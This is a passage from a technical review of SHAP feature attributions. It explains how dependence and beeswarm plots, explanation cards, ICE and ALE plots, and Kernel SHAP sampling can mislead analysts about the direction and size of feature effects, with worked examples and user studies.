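Existing studies only partly answer this question. *CLE-SH* (2024), which describes a software package for interpreting SHAP values, fits a straight line, a parabola and an S-shaped curve to each continuous feature's SHAP values. The S-shaped curve fitted best most often, followed by the parabola and then the line. Most of these effects were therefore non-linear, but reversals seem to be much less common, because an S-shaped curve never changes direction and a parabola may turn outside the range of the data.

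Comparing the strength of a feature's interactions with that of its main effect can help indicate whether its effect reverses across contexts. *Linked shrinkage to improve estimation of interaction effects in regression models* (2023) splits SHAP importance into main effects and interactions in a regression on health data. Main effects were stronger for most variables (body-mass index was an exception), but interactions also mattered for a fair share of them. A feature's effect can still reverse when its main effect is stronger, because its SHAP value contains only half of each pairwise interaction. In the two-feature model, reversals begin once the interaction score of $x_1$ exceeds half of its main-effect score.

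Oh labels a feature "reversed" in a prediction if its standalone and in-context effects have opposite signs and both are large enough to matter. Such cases were rare in Oh's benchmarks, which is some reassurance about cancellation, because the two effects can cancel only if their signs differ. But the label misses other reversals. In $f=x_1x_2$, the direction of $x_1$'s effect depends on $x_2$, yet $x_1$ counts as "amplified" under Oh's rules because its standalone effect is zero.

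In models of four real datasets, Oh also compared pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values. In 45% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, the two features had different labels, such as "standalone" and "amplified". Features with nearly equal SHAP values therefore often behave differently, even if few of the differences are reversals.

To survey directly how often a feature's effect changes direction, researchers could take the top-ranked features in many real datasets and several kinds of model. They would change each feature alone in real rows, within a realistic range, and record whether the prediction rose or fell. They could then count how often the direction differs from the majority, ignoring changes too small to matter, and retrain the models to see which reversals persist. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*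 (2026) provides a measure of how much a feature's effect varies between rows. Researchers would need to compare that spread with the average effect, because a spread of 1 rarely reverses an effect that averages 5 but often reverses one that averages 0.5.

The same data would show how often the top features change places when in-context effects replace SHAP values in the ranking. To learn whether the ranking misleads people by hiding the direction of effects, researchers could show it to analysts and ask them to predict how the model's predictions for particular rows change when one feature increases.

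## What dependence and beeswarm plots can and cannot show

Analysts usually use dependence plots and beeswarm plots to find the direction of a feature's effect. These plots show the feature's signed SHAP value for every row, so they keep much of the information that the ranking loses by averaging. But each dot shows only one feature's share of a prediction, and that share can rise while the prediction falls.

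### Reading a dependence plot

The trend of the dots from left to right shows how a feature's SHAP value differs between rows with low and high values of the feature. In the census model, the dots at age 50 represent people who also have the education and jobs of 50-year-olds, so they don't directly show how a 30-year-old's prediction would change if an analyst changed only the age.

With interventional SHAP, the vertical spread at a single feature value comes entirely from interactions, but it understates them. In the two-feature model with $b=1$, the dots at $x_1=+1$ have heights of 0.5 and 1.5, while the in-context effects of $x_1$ in those rows are 0 and 2. The dots are half as far apart as the effects because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to $x_2$.

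With conditional SHAP, correlation can spread the dots even if the model has no interactions. Suppose the model is $x_1+x_2$, and both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ is then $x_1+r(x_1-x_2)/2$, so two rows with the same $x_1$ can have different values. Readers need to know which kind of SHAP a plot uses before they attribute its spread to interactions.

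The grey histogram along the bottom matters most where it is low, because a few dots can determine the trend there. If readers infer a trend across an empty stretch, no data in the plot support it. Analysts can also create gaps by hiding extreme values. SHAP's scatter plot documentation, for example, shows how to hide rows below the 1st and above the 99th percentile of age. This makes the crowded middle easier to read, but it can remove the rare rows with the largest effects. Making the dots partly transparent shows where they are dense without removing any.

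The ranking also affects which dependence plots people look at. The same documentation plots features chosen by importance. In the census data, age comes first by mean absolute SHAP value, but capital gain comes first by the 95th percentile of the absolute values.

### Choosing the colour

When the user lets the SHAP package choose the feature that colours the dots, it uses an approximation to find the feature most likely to interact with the plotted one. It sorts the rows by the plotted feature and splits them into groups with similar values. Within each group, it measures how strongly the SHAP values correlate with every other feature, and it picks the feature with the largest total across the groups. The R package shapviz uses SHAP interaction values if they are available and a rule of thumb otherwise, according to its manual page *SHAP Dependence Plot*.

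The software may colour a dependence plot by a feature that is merely correlated with the true interaction partner. Suppose a drug raises a patient's predicted risk only if body temperature is far from normal in either direction. Both very hot and very cold patients then have high SHAP values for the drug, so these values hardly correlate with temperature, although temperature is the true interaction partner. Patients with extreme temperatures are often in intensive care. If the table has a column for intensive care, it may correlate much more strongly with the SHAP values, and the software may colour the plot by that column even if the model never uses it.

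Choosing the colouring feature by hand doesn't remove the problem. If a feature $x_3$ agrees with $x_2$ in 90% of rows, colouring the plot for $x_1$ by $x_3$ gives nine dots in ten the same colour as $x_2$ would, so the pattern looks convincing either way. Trying several candidates helps, and the SHAP documentation includes code that colours the plot by each of the three most likely interaction partners in turn. For tree models, interaction values are a better check, because a feature that the model doesn't use has an interaction value of zero with every other feature. However, they only identify the partner in the model, which may itself be a proxy for some other real-world factor.

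### Reading a beeswarm plot

Each line of a beeswarm plot shows the same SHAP values as a dependence plot, but it shows the feature's own value by colour instead of by position on an axis. If the blue dots are on the left and the red dots on the right, rows with high values of the feature tend to have higher SHAP values.

A U-shaped effect produces a different pattern. In the model $(x_1^2-1)+x_2$ from the previous section, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is lowest when $x_1$ is zero. About 68% of rows have $x_1$ between −1 and 1, and their mostly purple dots crowd on the left, at SHAP values between −1 and 0. The blue and red dots for very low and very high values of $x_1$ mix on the right. An upside-down U would put the mixed colours on the left and the purple on the right.

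On a beeswarm plot, the reader can recognise a U-shaped relationship but can't tell where the curve turns. Suppose a model predicts the lowest risk at some body temperature, and the colour scale runs from 35 to 41 °C. Turning points at 36.8 °C and 37.5 °C would be 30% and 42% of the way along the scale, in neighbouring shades between blue and purple, and the scale is marked only "low" and "high". On a dependence plot, the reader can find the turning point on the horizontal axis.

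Enouen and Liu make the same objection: colour preserves the feature's value in theory, but not well enough in practice. They add that SHAP uses the same red and blue for its output, where red means a positive contribution, so it is easy to confuse a high feature value with a high SHAP value. They recommend looking at the curve for each feature, and suggest that people who won't do so might be better off with a beeswarm plot without colour. Removing the colour would prevent the confusion, but also remove the only sign of direction and of the U-shape. It seems better to keep the colour and use it to decide which dependence plots to open.

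Beeswarm plots can also hide small groups. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends the plot for showing the size, direction and spread of effects across patients, but advises against it if a clinically important group has very few patients, since the majority's dots can hide theirs. For explaining one patient's risk, it prefers the waterfall plot, which starts at the average prediction and adds the SHAP values one by one until it reaches that patient's prediction.

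### A rising SHAP value and a falling prediction

Neither plot reliably shows what happens to a prediction when one feature changes. The two-feature model with $b=1.5$ is enough to demonstrate this:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+1.5\,x_1x_2,\qquad \phi_1=x_1(1+0.75\,x_2),\qquad \phi_2=0.75\,x_1x_2 .$$

Consider only the rows with $x_2=-1$, and switch $x_1$ from −1 to +1:

| $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ | Prediction |
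|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| +1 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Change | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The SHAP value of $x_1$ rises by 0.5 while the prediction falls by 1. The SHAP value of $x_2$ absorbs the difference. Although $x_2$ itself stays at −1, its SHAP value contains half of the interaction, so it changes whenever $x_1$ does. In general, if $x$ becomes $x'$,

$$f(x')-f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl[\phi_j(x')-\phi_j(x)\bigr],$$

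and a dependence plot shows only one term of this sum.

In half the rows, $x_1$ lowers the prediction, but its dependence plot doesn't show this even when coloured by the right interaction partner, $x_2$. The dots with $x_2=+1$ rise from −1.75 to 1.75 and those with $x_2=-1$ rise from −0.25 to 0.25, so both colours slope upwards. The beeswarm plot doesn't show it either. All the blue dots for $x_1$ are on the left and all the red ones on the right, as they would be if $x_1$ always raised the prediction. The only hint of an interaction in the beeswarm plot is in the line for $x_2$, where both piles mix blue and red.

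This happens for any $b$ between 1 and 2, since reversals begin at $b=1$. When $b$ is above 2, the dots with $x_2=-1$ slope downwards, so the coloured plot shows the reversal.

SHAP interaction values can fix the plot in this example. shapviz can draw main effects and interaction effects separately, and it doubles the interaction effects because SHAP splits each one equally between the two features. Here the main effect is $x_1$ and the doubled interaction is $1.5\,x_1x_2$, which add up to the model. With three or more interacting features, one pair of plots is not enough.

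SHAP's own documentation contains a similar misreading of a plot. In the census model, better-educated 20-year-olds have lower SHAP values for age than 20-year-olds with less schooling, and the documentation says they are therefore less likely to earn over $50,000. This doesn't follow, because education has its own SHAP value, which could be high enough to give the better-educated group the higher predicted chance.

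### Three readings of a heart-disease plot

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, examine what a doctor might wrongly conclude from a dependence plot. They trained models on a public dataset that combines records from several hospitals, to predict whether a patient has heart disease. Their example patient is 43 years old and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. In the dependence plot for an ensemble of 100 shallow trees, most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. The values rise with age and are around zero at 53. Three conclusions are tempting:

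- **Stability:** similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
- **Extrapolation:** this patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53.
- **Monotonicity:** the predicted risk rises with age.

Stability requires the model itself to be stable. Let $U$ be a region around the patient $x_0$. The SHAP values are locally stable in $U$ if, for every feature $j$ and every $x$ in $U$,

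$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)|\le\varepsilon_j .$$

Because the SHAP values and the average prediction add up to the prediction, the model's prediction anywhere in the region can then differ from its prediction for the patient by at most $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_d$. A random forest with trees of unlimited depth failed this test. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of almost the same age had both positive and negative SHAP values for age.

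A stable model isn't enough, however. In the two-feature model with $b=1$, the prediction is zero in every row with $x_2=-1$, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ still ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. The doctor has to check the SHAP values themselves, which the dependence plot shows.

A guarantee of local stability would also help someone who has only the explanation. As described earlier, a recipient cannot conclude anything certain from interventional SHAP values alone about how a sufficiently complex model treats other people. Günther and colleagues prove that the recipient can do so if also given the region and the tolerances, provided the tolerances are small enough. For a score between 0 and 1, their sum must be smaller than either $f(x_0)$ or $1-f(x_0)$. If a patient's score is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.2, everyone in the region must score between 0.5 and 0.9.

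Stability alone does not justify extrapolating from a plot or inferring monotonicity from it. Günther and colleagues found a patient whose nearest neighbours' dots rose with age, but the prediction fell when they changed only the patient's age. They suggest that other features' SHAP values may have changed with age. For example, among the neighbours with exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion), the SHAP value for angina varied from 0.3 to 0.5, so it depended on something other than the angina. This trained model shows the same pattern as the $b=1.5$ example.

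Both readings are safe if the model is additive, because each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature. But the doctor only needs the plotted feature to have little or no interaction with the others. In the model $x_1+x_2x_3$, for example, the plot for $x_1$ correctly shows how the prediction changes with $x_1$, even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact.

### From low spread to an additive model

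Trained models are rarely additive everywhere, but they may be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that low vertical spread is evidence of this. Suppose that for every feature $j$, the variance of its SHAP value among rows with the same feature value averages at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j(X)\mid X_j)\bigr]\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $X$ is a random row from the region $U$. Then the additive model

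$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[\phi_j(X)\mid X_j=x_j]$$

approximates $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. The constant is the overall average prediction that SHAP uses as its baseline. Each other term is the average height of the dots at one feature value, so an analyst can estimate it by fitting a curve through a dependence plot.

The proof is to square the error $f-g$, which is the sum of the differences between each SHAP value and its curve. The square expands into $d^2$ products of two differences, each of which averages at most $\varepsilon$.

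In the two-feature model with $b=1.5$, both SHAP values lie 0.75 above or below their average at each feature value, so $\varepsilon=0.5625$ and the bound is $4\times0.5625=2.25$. The additive approximation $g=x_1$ has error $1.5\,x_1x_2$, whose mean square is exactly 2.25, so the bound can't be tightened in general. It weakens as features are added. With ten features whose SHAP values typically lie 0.1 from their curves, the additive approximation's typical error could be as large as 1.

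The condition must hold for every feature, including those that don't interest the analyst. If $U$ contains only the rows with $x_2=-1$, the plot for $x_1$ has no vertical spread, but its trend has the wrong direction. The plot for $x_2$ shows the problem, because its dots all have the same feature value but heights of either −0.75 or 0.75.

Günther and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If an additive model is within $\varepsilon$ of $f$ everywhere, including on the unrealistic inputs that interventional SHAP creates, the average variance of the SHAP values at a given feature value is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. Additivity in only one region doesn't guarantee a small variance. For rows with $x_2=-1$, the model follows the additive rule $-0.5\,x_1$, but the SHAP value of $x_2$ still varies among them because the background data contain rows with $x_2=+1$.

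An additive approximation that the theorem guarantees to be accurate on average can still be wrong about the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, because the error $d^2\varepsilon$ is averaged over rows as they occur. An example is $f=x_1x_2$, where the features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of $r=0.95$. The interventional SHAP value of $x_1$ is $(x_1x_2-r)/2$. Its variance around its curve averages only 0.024, so the theorem guarantees an additive approximation with a mean squared error below 0.1, compared with a variance of 1.9 for the predictions. The curve through the dots, $r(x_1^2-1)/2$, is U-shaped and has the same height at $x_1=-1$ and $x_1=+1$. But in a row where both features are −1, changing $x_1$ to +1 lowers the prediction from 1 to −1.

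### The explanation card and its envelope

To catch such cases, Günther and colleagues propose giving the doctor an explanation card, which combines the dependence plot with a direct check of the model and short instructions for reading it. The card covers the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and shows a curve fitted to their SHAP values. An envelope of two dotted lines shows how far the predictions could depart from that curve. Günther and colleagues also consider using cards to meet legal transparency duties.

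The software calculates the envelope by varying the feature in each neighbour's row and running the model again. For neighbour $x_i$ and a new value $t$ of feature $j$, it computes

$$c_i(t)=f(t,\,x_{i,-j})-f(x_i)+\phi_j(x_i),$$

where $x_{i,-j}$ stands for the neighbour's other features. This is the change in the prediction, shifted so that the curve passes through the neighbour's own dot. The dotted lines are the highest and lowest of these curves at each $t$. If they are close together and follow the dots, the doctor can read the plot as an approximate guide to the prediction.

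For the rows with $x_2=-1$ in the $b=1.5$ model, the envelope at $x_1=+1$ runs from −1.25 to 0.25. It is 1.5 wide, although the SHAP value rises by only 0.5 across the whole plot. The envelope is also wide in the example with correlated features, where the curves for the rows $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ are 2 units apart at $x_1=+1$.

In the heart-disease data, the same ensemble produced a narrow envelope for one patient and a wide one for another, so no single judgment about whether its dependence plots are trustworthy would have been right for both. Günther and colleagues present the wide envelope as useful because a doctor who sees it knows not to relate the plot to the prediction.

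The card's envelope covers only the rows that the software checked, and a single unusual neighbour can widen it. Patients counted as "similar" can also differ widely. For one patient in the paper, the region included men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 milligrams per decilitre. A doctor who can run the model and is interested in just one patient could vary that patient's age directly, without using SHAP.

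### Partial dependence, individual curves and accumulated effects

Three older kinds of plot show the model's output instead of SHAP values. One of them, the partial dependence plot, graphs the interventional value function $v(\{j\})$, which is the average prediction when feature $j$ is set to the same value in every row. For an additive model, this curve differs from the SHAP curve only by a constant.

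The averaging can hide interactions. For $x_1+1.5\,x_1x_2$, the partial dependence curve of $x_1$ is $x_1$, which does not show that the effect reverses in some rows. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) warn in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that opposite effects can cancel and produce a flat curve, which they consider a serious hazard in safety-critical engineering.

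Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw one curve per row instead of averaging them. In the $b=1.5$ model, half of the curves have a slope of 2.5 and half have a slope of −0.5, so the reversal is obvious. ICE curves show most directly how the prediction for a given row would change with the feature, and the explanation card uses them to build its envelope. With thousands of rows, the curves cover one another. Palar and colleagues shift the curves to pass through a common point, which makes differences in slope easier to see.

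They also compute a score from the curves by taking the standard deviation of the predictions along each curve and averaging over the rows. For $x_1$ in the $b=1.5$ model, this score is 1.5, which equals the average size of the in-context effect. The standard deviation of the partial dependence curve and the mean absolute SHAP value are both 1, so they understate that effect.

Partial dependence and ICE plots change one feature without adjusting the others. When features are correlated, the plots can therefore rely on predictions for rows that would never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Palar and colleagues assume independent inputs for this reason. That assumption is reasonable when engineers choose which designs to simulate, but less so for data about people.

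Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu introduced, reduce this problem. The method divides the feature's range into short intervals. For the rows in each interval, it changes the feature's value from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the other features fixed and averages the changes in the prediction. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. The feature's value changes only slightly in each row, so the altered rows remain fairly realistic.

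ALE plots still average over rows, so they hide the reversal in the $b=1.5$ model just as partial dependence does. When features are correlated, the ALE curve also joins effects measured in different rows. In the example $f=x_1x_2$ with correlated features, raising $x_1$ mostly lowers predictions in rows with low $x_1$, where $x_2$ is mostly negative, and mostly raises them in rows with high $x_1$, where $x_2$ is mostly positive. The ALE curve is therefore U-shaped, although each row's prediction changes linearly with $x_1$. The table shows each method's plot for $x_1$, with the average curves centred at zero.

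| Plot | $x_1+1.5\,x_1x_2$, independent features | $x_1x_2$, correlation $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP dependence, average height of the dots | $x_1$ | $r(x_1^2-1)/2$ |
| Partial dependence | $x_1$ | Flat |
| ICE | Lines with slopes 2.5 and −0.5 | Lines with slope $x_2$ |
| ALE | $x_1$ | $r(x_1^2-1)/2$ |

Only the ICE curves show how the prediction for each row changes with the feature in both models. But in the correlated model, the far ends of the curves describe combinations of features that hardly exist, so each curve is reliable only near the row's actual feature value. A dependence plot with a few ICE curves drawn over it would show both where the data are and how the model behaves there.

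### How people read SHAP charts

Most experiments with users concern charts of a single prediction. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot of a model's price predictions for houses in Boston. A force plot shows all the SHAP values in one horizontal bar, with positive and negative contributions on opposite sides. Each participant saw two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. The first experiment had 267 participants, and a follow-up with redesigned waterfall and force plots had 279.

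Participants did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though the waterfall plot shows explicitly how the contributions add up and some questions tested that. They did worse with the force plot in the first experiment, mainly when they saw it first, but the difference was less clear in the follow-up. The redesigned charts didn't noticeably improve the answers, and familiarity with charts made no significant difference. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

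Collaris and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. SHAP values alone can't answer this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The researchers suspect that many relied on common sense, for example that more crime makes houses cheaper. If so, the charts didn't cause the mistake, but they didn't prevent it either. A dependence plot may make this kind of extrapolation even more tempting, because it shows a slope to follow.

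Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 participants, of whom 438 compared six charts that explain single loan decisions. The average comprehension score was 39.7 for SHAP waterfall plots, 38.7 for force plots and 23.9 for ceteris-paribus profiles, which are ICE curves for a single row. Yet participants who saw the ceteris-paribus profiles trusted the model most.

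This doesn't show that SHAP charts are better than ICE curves for predicting the effect of a change. The comprehension questions asked for the model's decision, the most important feature and the features that pushed towards each outcome. SHAP charts show the last two directly, while readers of the profiles have to infer them. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles aren't meant to show feature importance. When they added explicit numbers to the profiles, comprehension improved substantially. The high trust isn't evidence of understanding either, because the model favoured men over women and participants who understood it better tended to trust it less.

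Global plots have had much less testing. *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cunha, 2025) describes an experiment in which 11 people with a mathematical or statistical background tried to classify patients from a diabetes dataset, with the disease presented as an unknown illness among aliens. They classified 37.5% correctly with beeswarm plots, 40.6% with bar charts and 25% with waterfall plots. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with three or four people per chart, only a very large difference would have been. Classifying single rows is also a poor test of a beeswarm plot, whose purpose is to summarise many rows.

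Other studies offer only limited evidence. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, experts found a global SHAP plot for a credit model misleading and hard to understand. One doubted the plot's apparent implication that moving money from savings to a checking account would improve an applicant's chances, which is again a question about extrapolation. For *FINCH* (2025), a tool that visualises interactions, researchers tested people who already knew SHAP well. All of them struggled with its display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

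In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using explanation tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197 more. They found that experts misread the tools' charts, but the study was not designed to identify which features of a plot cause which mistakes.

Collaris and colleagues leave beeswarm plots to future work, and Günther and colleagues do the same with user tests of their three readings and their cards. There is still no large experiment in which people see a beeswarm or dependence plot and predict how the output for a particular row will change when one feature increases. It should include rows like those with $x_2=-1$ in the $b=1.5$ model, where the dots rise while the prediction falls. Giving other participants ICE curves or an explanation card for the same rows would show whether either one keeps people from wrongly predicting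 a rise.

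## How Kernel SHAP handles interactions and limited sampling

The examples in the last few sections used exact SHAP values. Software can compute these quickly for tree models, but it usually has to estimate them for neural networks and other models without a special algorithm. Kernel SHAP is the most popular estimation method. Because of interactions, its estimates can give a feature credit that the exact calculation would not.

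### The regression

Kernel SHAP explains a row $x$ by fitting a linear regression to the value function. The software goes through four steps:

1. Choose some sets of features, leaving out the empty set and the set of all features.
2. For each set $S$, calculate the interventional $v(S)$ from the background rows.
3. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in $S$, with one coefficient per feature.
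4. While fitting, force the coefficients to add up to the gap between the row's prediction and the average prediction.

The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values. In symbols, they minimise

$$\sum_{S} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing),$$

where the weight of a set with $s$ of the $d$ features is

$$w(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)} .$$

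With four features, the weights are 0.25 for sets of one, 0.125 for sets of two and 0.25 for sets of three. The formula would give the empty and full sets infinite weight, so the regression matches their values exactly.

If the regression includes every set, its coefficients are the exact Shapley values, as Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. With many features, using every set would take too long, so the software samples them. The basic version draws sets with probability proportional to their weight, then counts each drawn set equally. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) describes two refinements in the SHAP package. When the package draws a set, it also uses the complementary set, which contains all the other features. If the budget covers every set of a given size, it uses them all instead of sampling.

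If the model is additive, sampling causes no error as long as the software draws enough sets to determine the regression's coefficients. For such a model, every $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$ is the sum of the SHAP values of the features in $S$, so the regression fits any sampled sets perfectly. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms this for linear models on two datasets, where Kernel SHAP's estimates differed from the exact values only by rounding.

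### How an interaction becomes an error

Suppose a model has four features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 only if features 1 and 2 are both 1. All four features equal 1 in the row to explain, and the background is a single row of zeros. Then $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains both features 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise. The exact SHAP values are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

If the software evaluates only the four one-feature sets, it finds $v(S)=0$ each time. Coefficients of zero would fit these values best, but the coefficients have to add up to 1, so the regression assigns 0.25 to every feature, including the two that the model ignores. Adding the complementary three-feature sets lets the regression return the exact values, because leaving out feature 1 or 2 makes the output 0, while leaving out feature 3 or 4 doesn't change it.

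The same pairs of sets are not enough for a three-way interaction. If the model returns 1 only when features 1, 2 and 3 are all 1, the regression gives each of them 0.375 instead of 1/3. Because the values must sum to 1, the fourth feature, which the model ignores, gets −0.125. Adding the two-feature sets corrects all four values.

| Sets in the regression | Features 1 and 2 interact | Features 1, 2 and 3 interact |
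|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| One and three features | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.375, −0.125 |
| One, two and three features | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0 |

Software would not make these errors with four features, because it can use all 14 sets. With many features, it has to leave out most of the possible sets, and similar errors can occur.

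Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works for one interaction and not the other. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ is in the set and −1 if it is not. The two value functions are then

$$\tfrac14(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2)$$

and

$$\tfrac18(1+s_1+s_2+s_3+s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3+s_1s_2s_3).$$

Going from a set to its complement flips the sign of every $s_i$, so a product of two has the same value for both sets. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that such terms don't affect the Shapley values and that, with paired sampling, they don't affect the estimates either. The rest of the first function is additive, so a linear regression fits it perfectly. The second function still contains $s_1s_2s_3$, which a linear regression can't fit.

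Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that paired Kernel SHAP is exact if no interaction involves more than two features. They also show that larger interactions can cause errors in the estimated SHAP values of features outside those interactions. In one of their examples, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while three other features are combined in a more complicated function. The exact SHAP value of feature 1 is −0.815, but paired Kernel SHAP with 100 random samples gave −0.859.

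Permutation sampling, another common method, avoids this leak. It adds the features one at a time in a random order, then in the reverse order, and averages the changes in $v(S)$. A single order and its reverse gave features 1 and 2 their exact values, but gave feature 4 a value of 1.481 instead of 0.600, so the method still needs many orders for features in large interactions. A feature that the model doesn't use always gets a value of zero, because adding it doesn't change $v(S)$. In a separate example with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found Kernel SHAP more efficient than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations.

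### Noise in a mean of absolute values

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the sampling error by explaining one prediction from the census data 250 times. Almost all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets, so halving the typical error takes four times as many sets. They also proposed pairing sets, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average across four datasets.

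Random errors in a signed SHAP value cancel over many runs. They don't cancel in the mean absolute SHAP value, because an error of −0.1 and an error of +0.1 both turn a true value of zero into 0.1. If the estimate is $\phi+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi+\varepsilon|\ge|\phi| .$$

For normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average absolute estimate is:

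| True size of the SHAP value | Average absolute estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.80\,\sigma$ |
| $0.5\,\sigma$ | $0.90\,\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | $1.17\,\sigma$ |
| $2\,\sigma$ | $2.02\,\sigma$ |

The bias hardly affects the top of a ranking, where SHAP values are large compared with the noise. At the bottom, a feature that the model ignores scores almost as high as one with a true value of $0.5\,\sigma$ in every row, and it can score higher if its own estimates are noisier. Explaining more rows doesn't reduce the bias, because the average still converges to the wrong value. To reduce it, the analyst has to evaluate more sets per row. For the mean square, a neater solution is to run Kernel SHAP twice with independent samples and average the product of the two estimates, since the independent errors cancel on average.

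Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation of the estimates is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. This keeps the noise small relative to the large values, but not necessarily relative to the small ones. If the SHAP values run from −0.5 to 1.5, the rule allows a standard deviation of up to 0.02. With that much noise, a feature that the model ignores would have a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.016.

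The order of the leading features can also be unstable. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, found that repeated runs on the census data produced different top-five lists for the same prediction. Their algorithms keep sampling until statistical tests confirm the leading features at a chosen error rate. However, the tests assume unbiased scores, and a mean of absolute values is biased when the estimates are noisy. For a global ranking, the tests could therefore confirm an order created by noise.

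### Settings that affect small attributions

Three settings of the SHAP package matter most for features near the bottom of the ranking.

By default, Kernel SHAP evaluates $2d+2048$ sets of features per prediction, where $d$ is the number of features, according to the SHAP documentation. With 11 features, that is 2,070, enough for all 2,046 sets. With 100 features, it is 2,248, enough for the 200 sets that contain one feature or all but one, but not for all 9,900 that contain two or all but two. Sampling noise therefore doesn't affect small attributions when there are few features, but can make up most of them when there are many. The R package *kernelshap* returns exact values for up to eight features by default and combines exact calculation with paired sampling for more.

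Kernel SHAP runs the model on every background row for every set, so explaining one row with 2,248 sets and 100 background rows takes 224,800 predictions. In a notebook from Contextual AI, a toolkit for explaining models, an older version of SHAP displays a warning about a background of 891 rows. It recommends summarising them with k-means clustering, which replaces the rows with a few weighted cluster centres.

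Replacing the background rows with cluster centres changes SHAP values little for a linear model, because the centres have nearly the same average as the original rows. For a curved effect, it can reduce an attribution to zero. Suppose the model returns $x^2$, and $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. A row with $x=0$ has a SHAP value of −1 with the original rows as the background, but 0 with a single cluster centre at 0.

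Taking a random sample of rows avoids this problem but can miss rare values. Feature C in the earlier example was present in 1% of rows and added 5 to the prediction. A random background of 100 rows has a 37% chance of containing none of these rows. In that case, C's SHAP value is zero in the 99% of rows without it, and its mean absolute SHAP value falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

Kernel SHAP can use sparse regression, controlled by the `l1_reg` setting, to keep only some of the features and set the SHAP values of the others to zero. In 2024, the SHAP documentation gave "auto" as the default but marked it as deprecated. That version's warnings named `num_features(10)`, which keeps ten features per prediction, as the planned replacement, and the current documentation no longer lists "auto". Because the rule has changed between versions, analysts should set `l1_reg` themselves. In Seldon's *KernelSHAP*,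 another implementation, a value of 0 or False turns sparse regression off, according to its documentation.

Keeping only ten features creates errors even in an additive model. Suppose each of 12 features contributes 0.5 to a prediction. If the regression drops two, the values for the other ten must still sum to 6, so each gets about 0.6. Over many rows, a feature that regularly ranks eleventh or twelfth would get a mean absolute SHAP value near zero, although it contributes to every prediction. Zeros at the bottom of a bar chart may therefore result from this setting, so they don't by themselves show that the model ignores those features.

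### Estimators since 2024

Musco and Witter changed which sets of features Kernel SHAP draws. The original weights favour very small and very large sets, while their method, Leverage SHAP, gives every set size the same total probability. They tested it on tree models, for which exact SHAP values are available, with ten evaluations per feature. The table shows the median squared error as a share of the sum of the squared SHAP values.

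| Dataset | Basic Kernel SHAP | SHAP package's version | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES (health survey) | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities and crime | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

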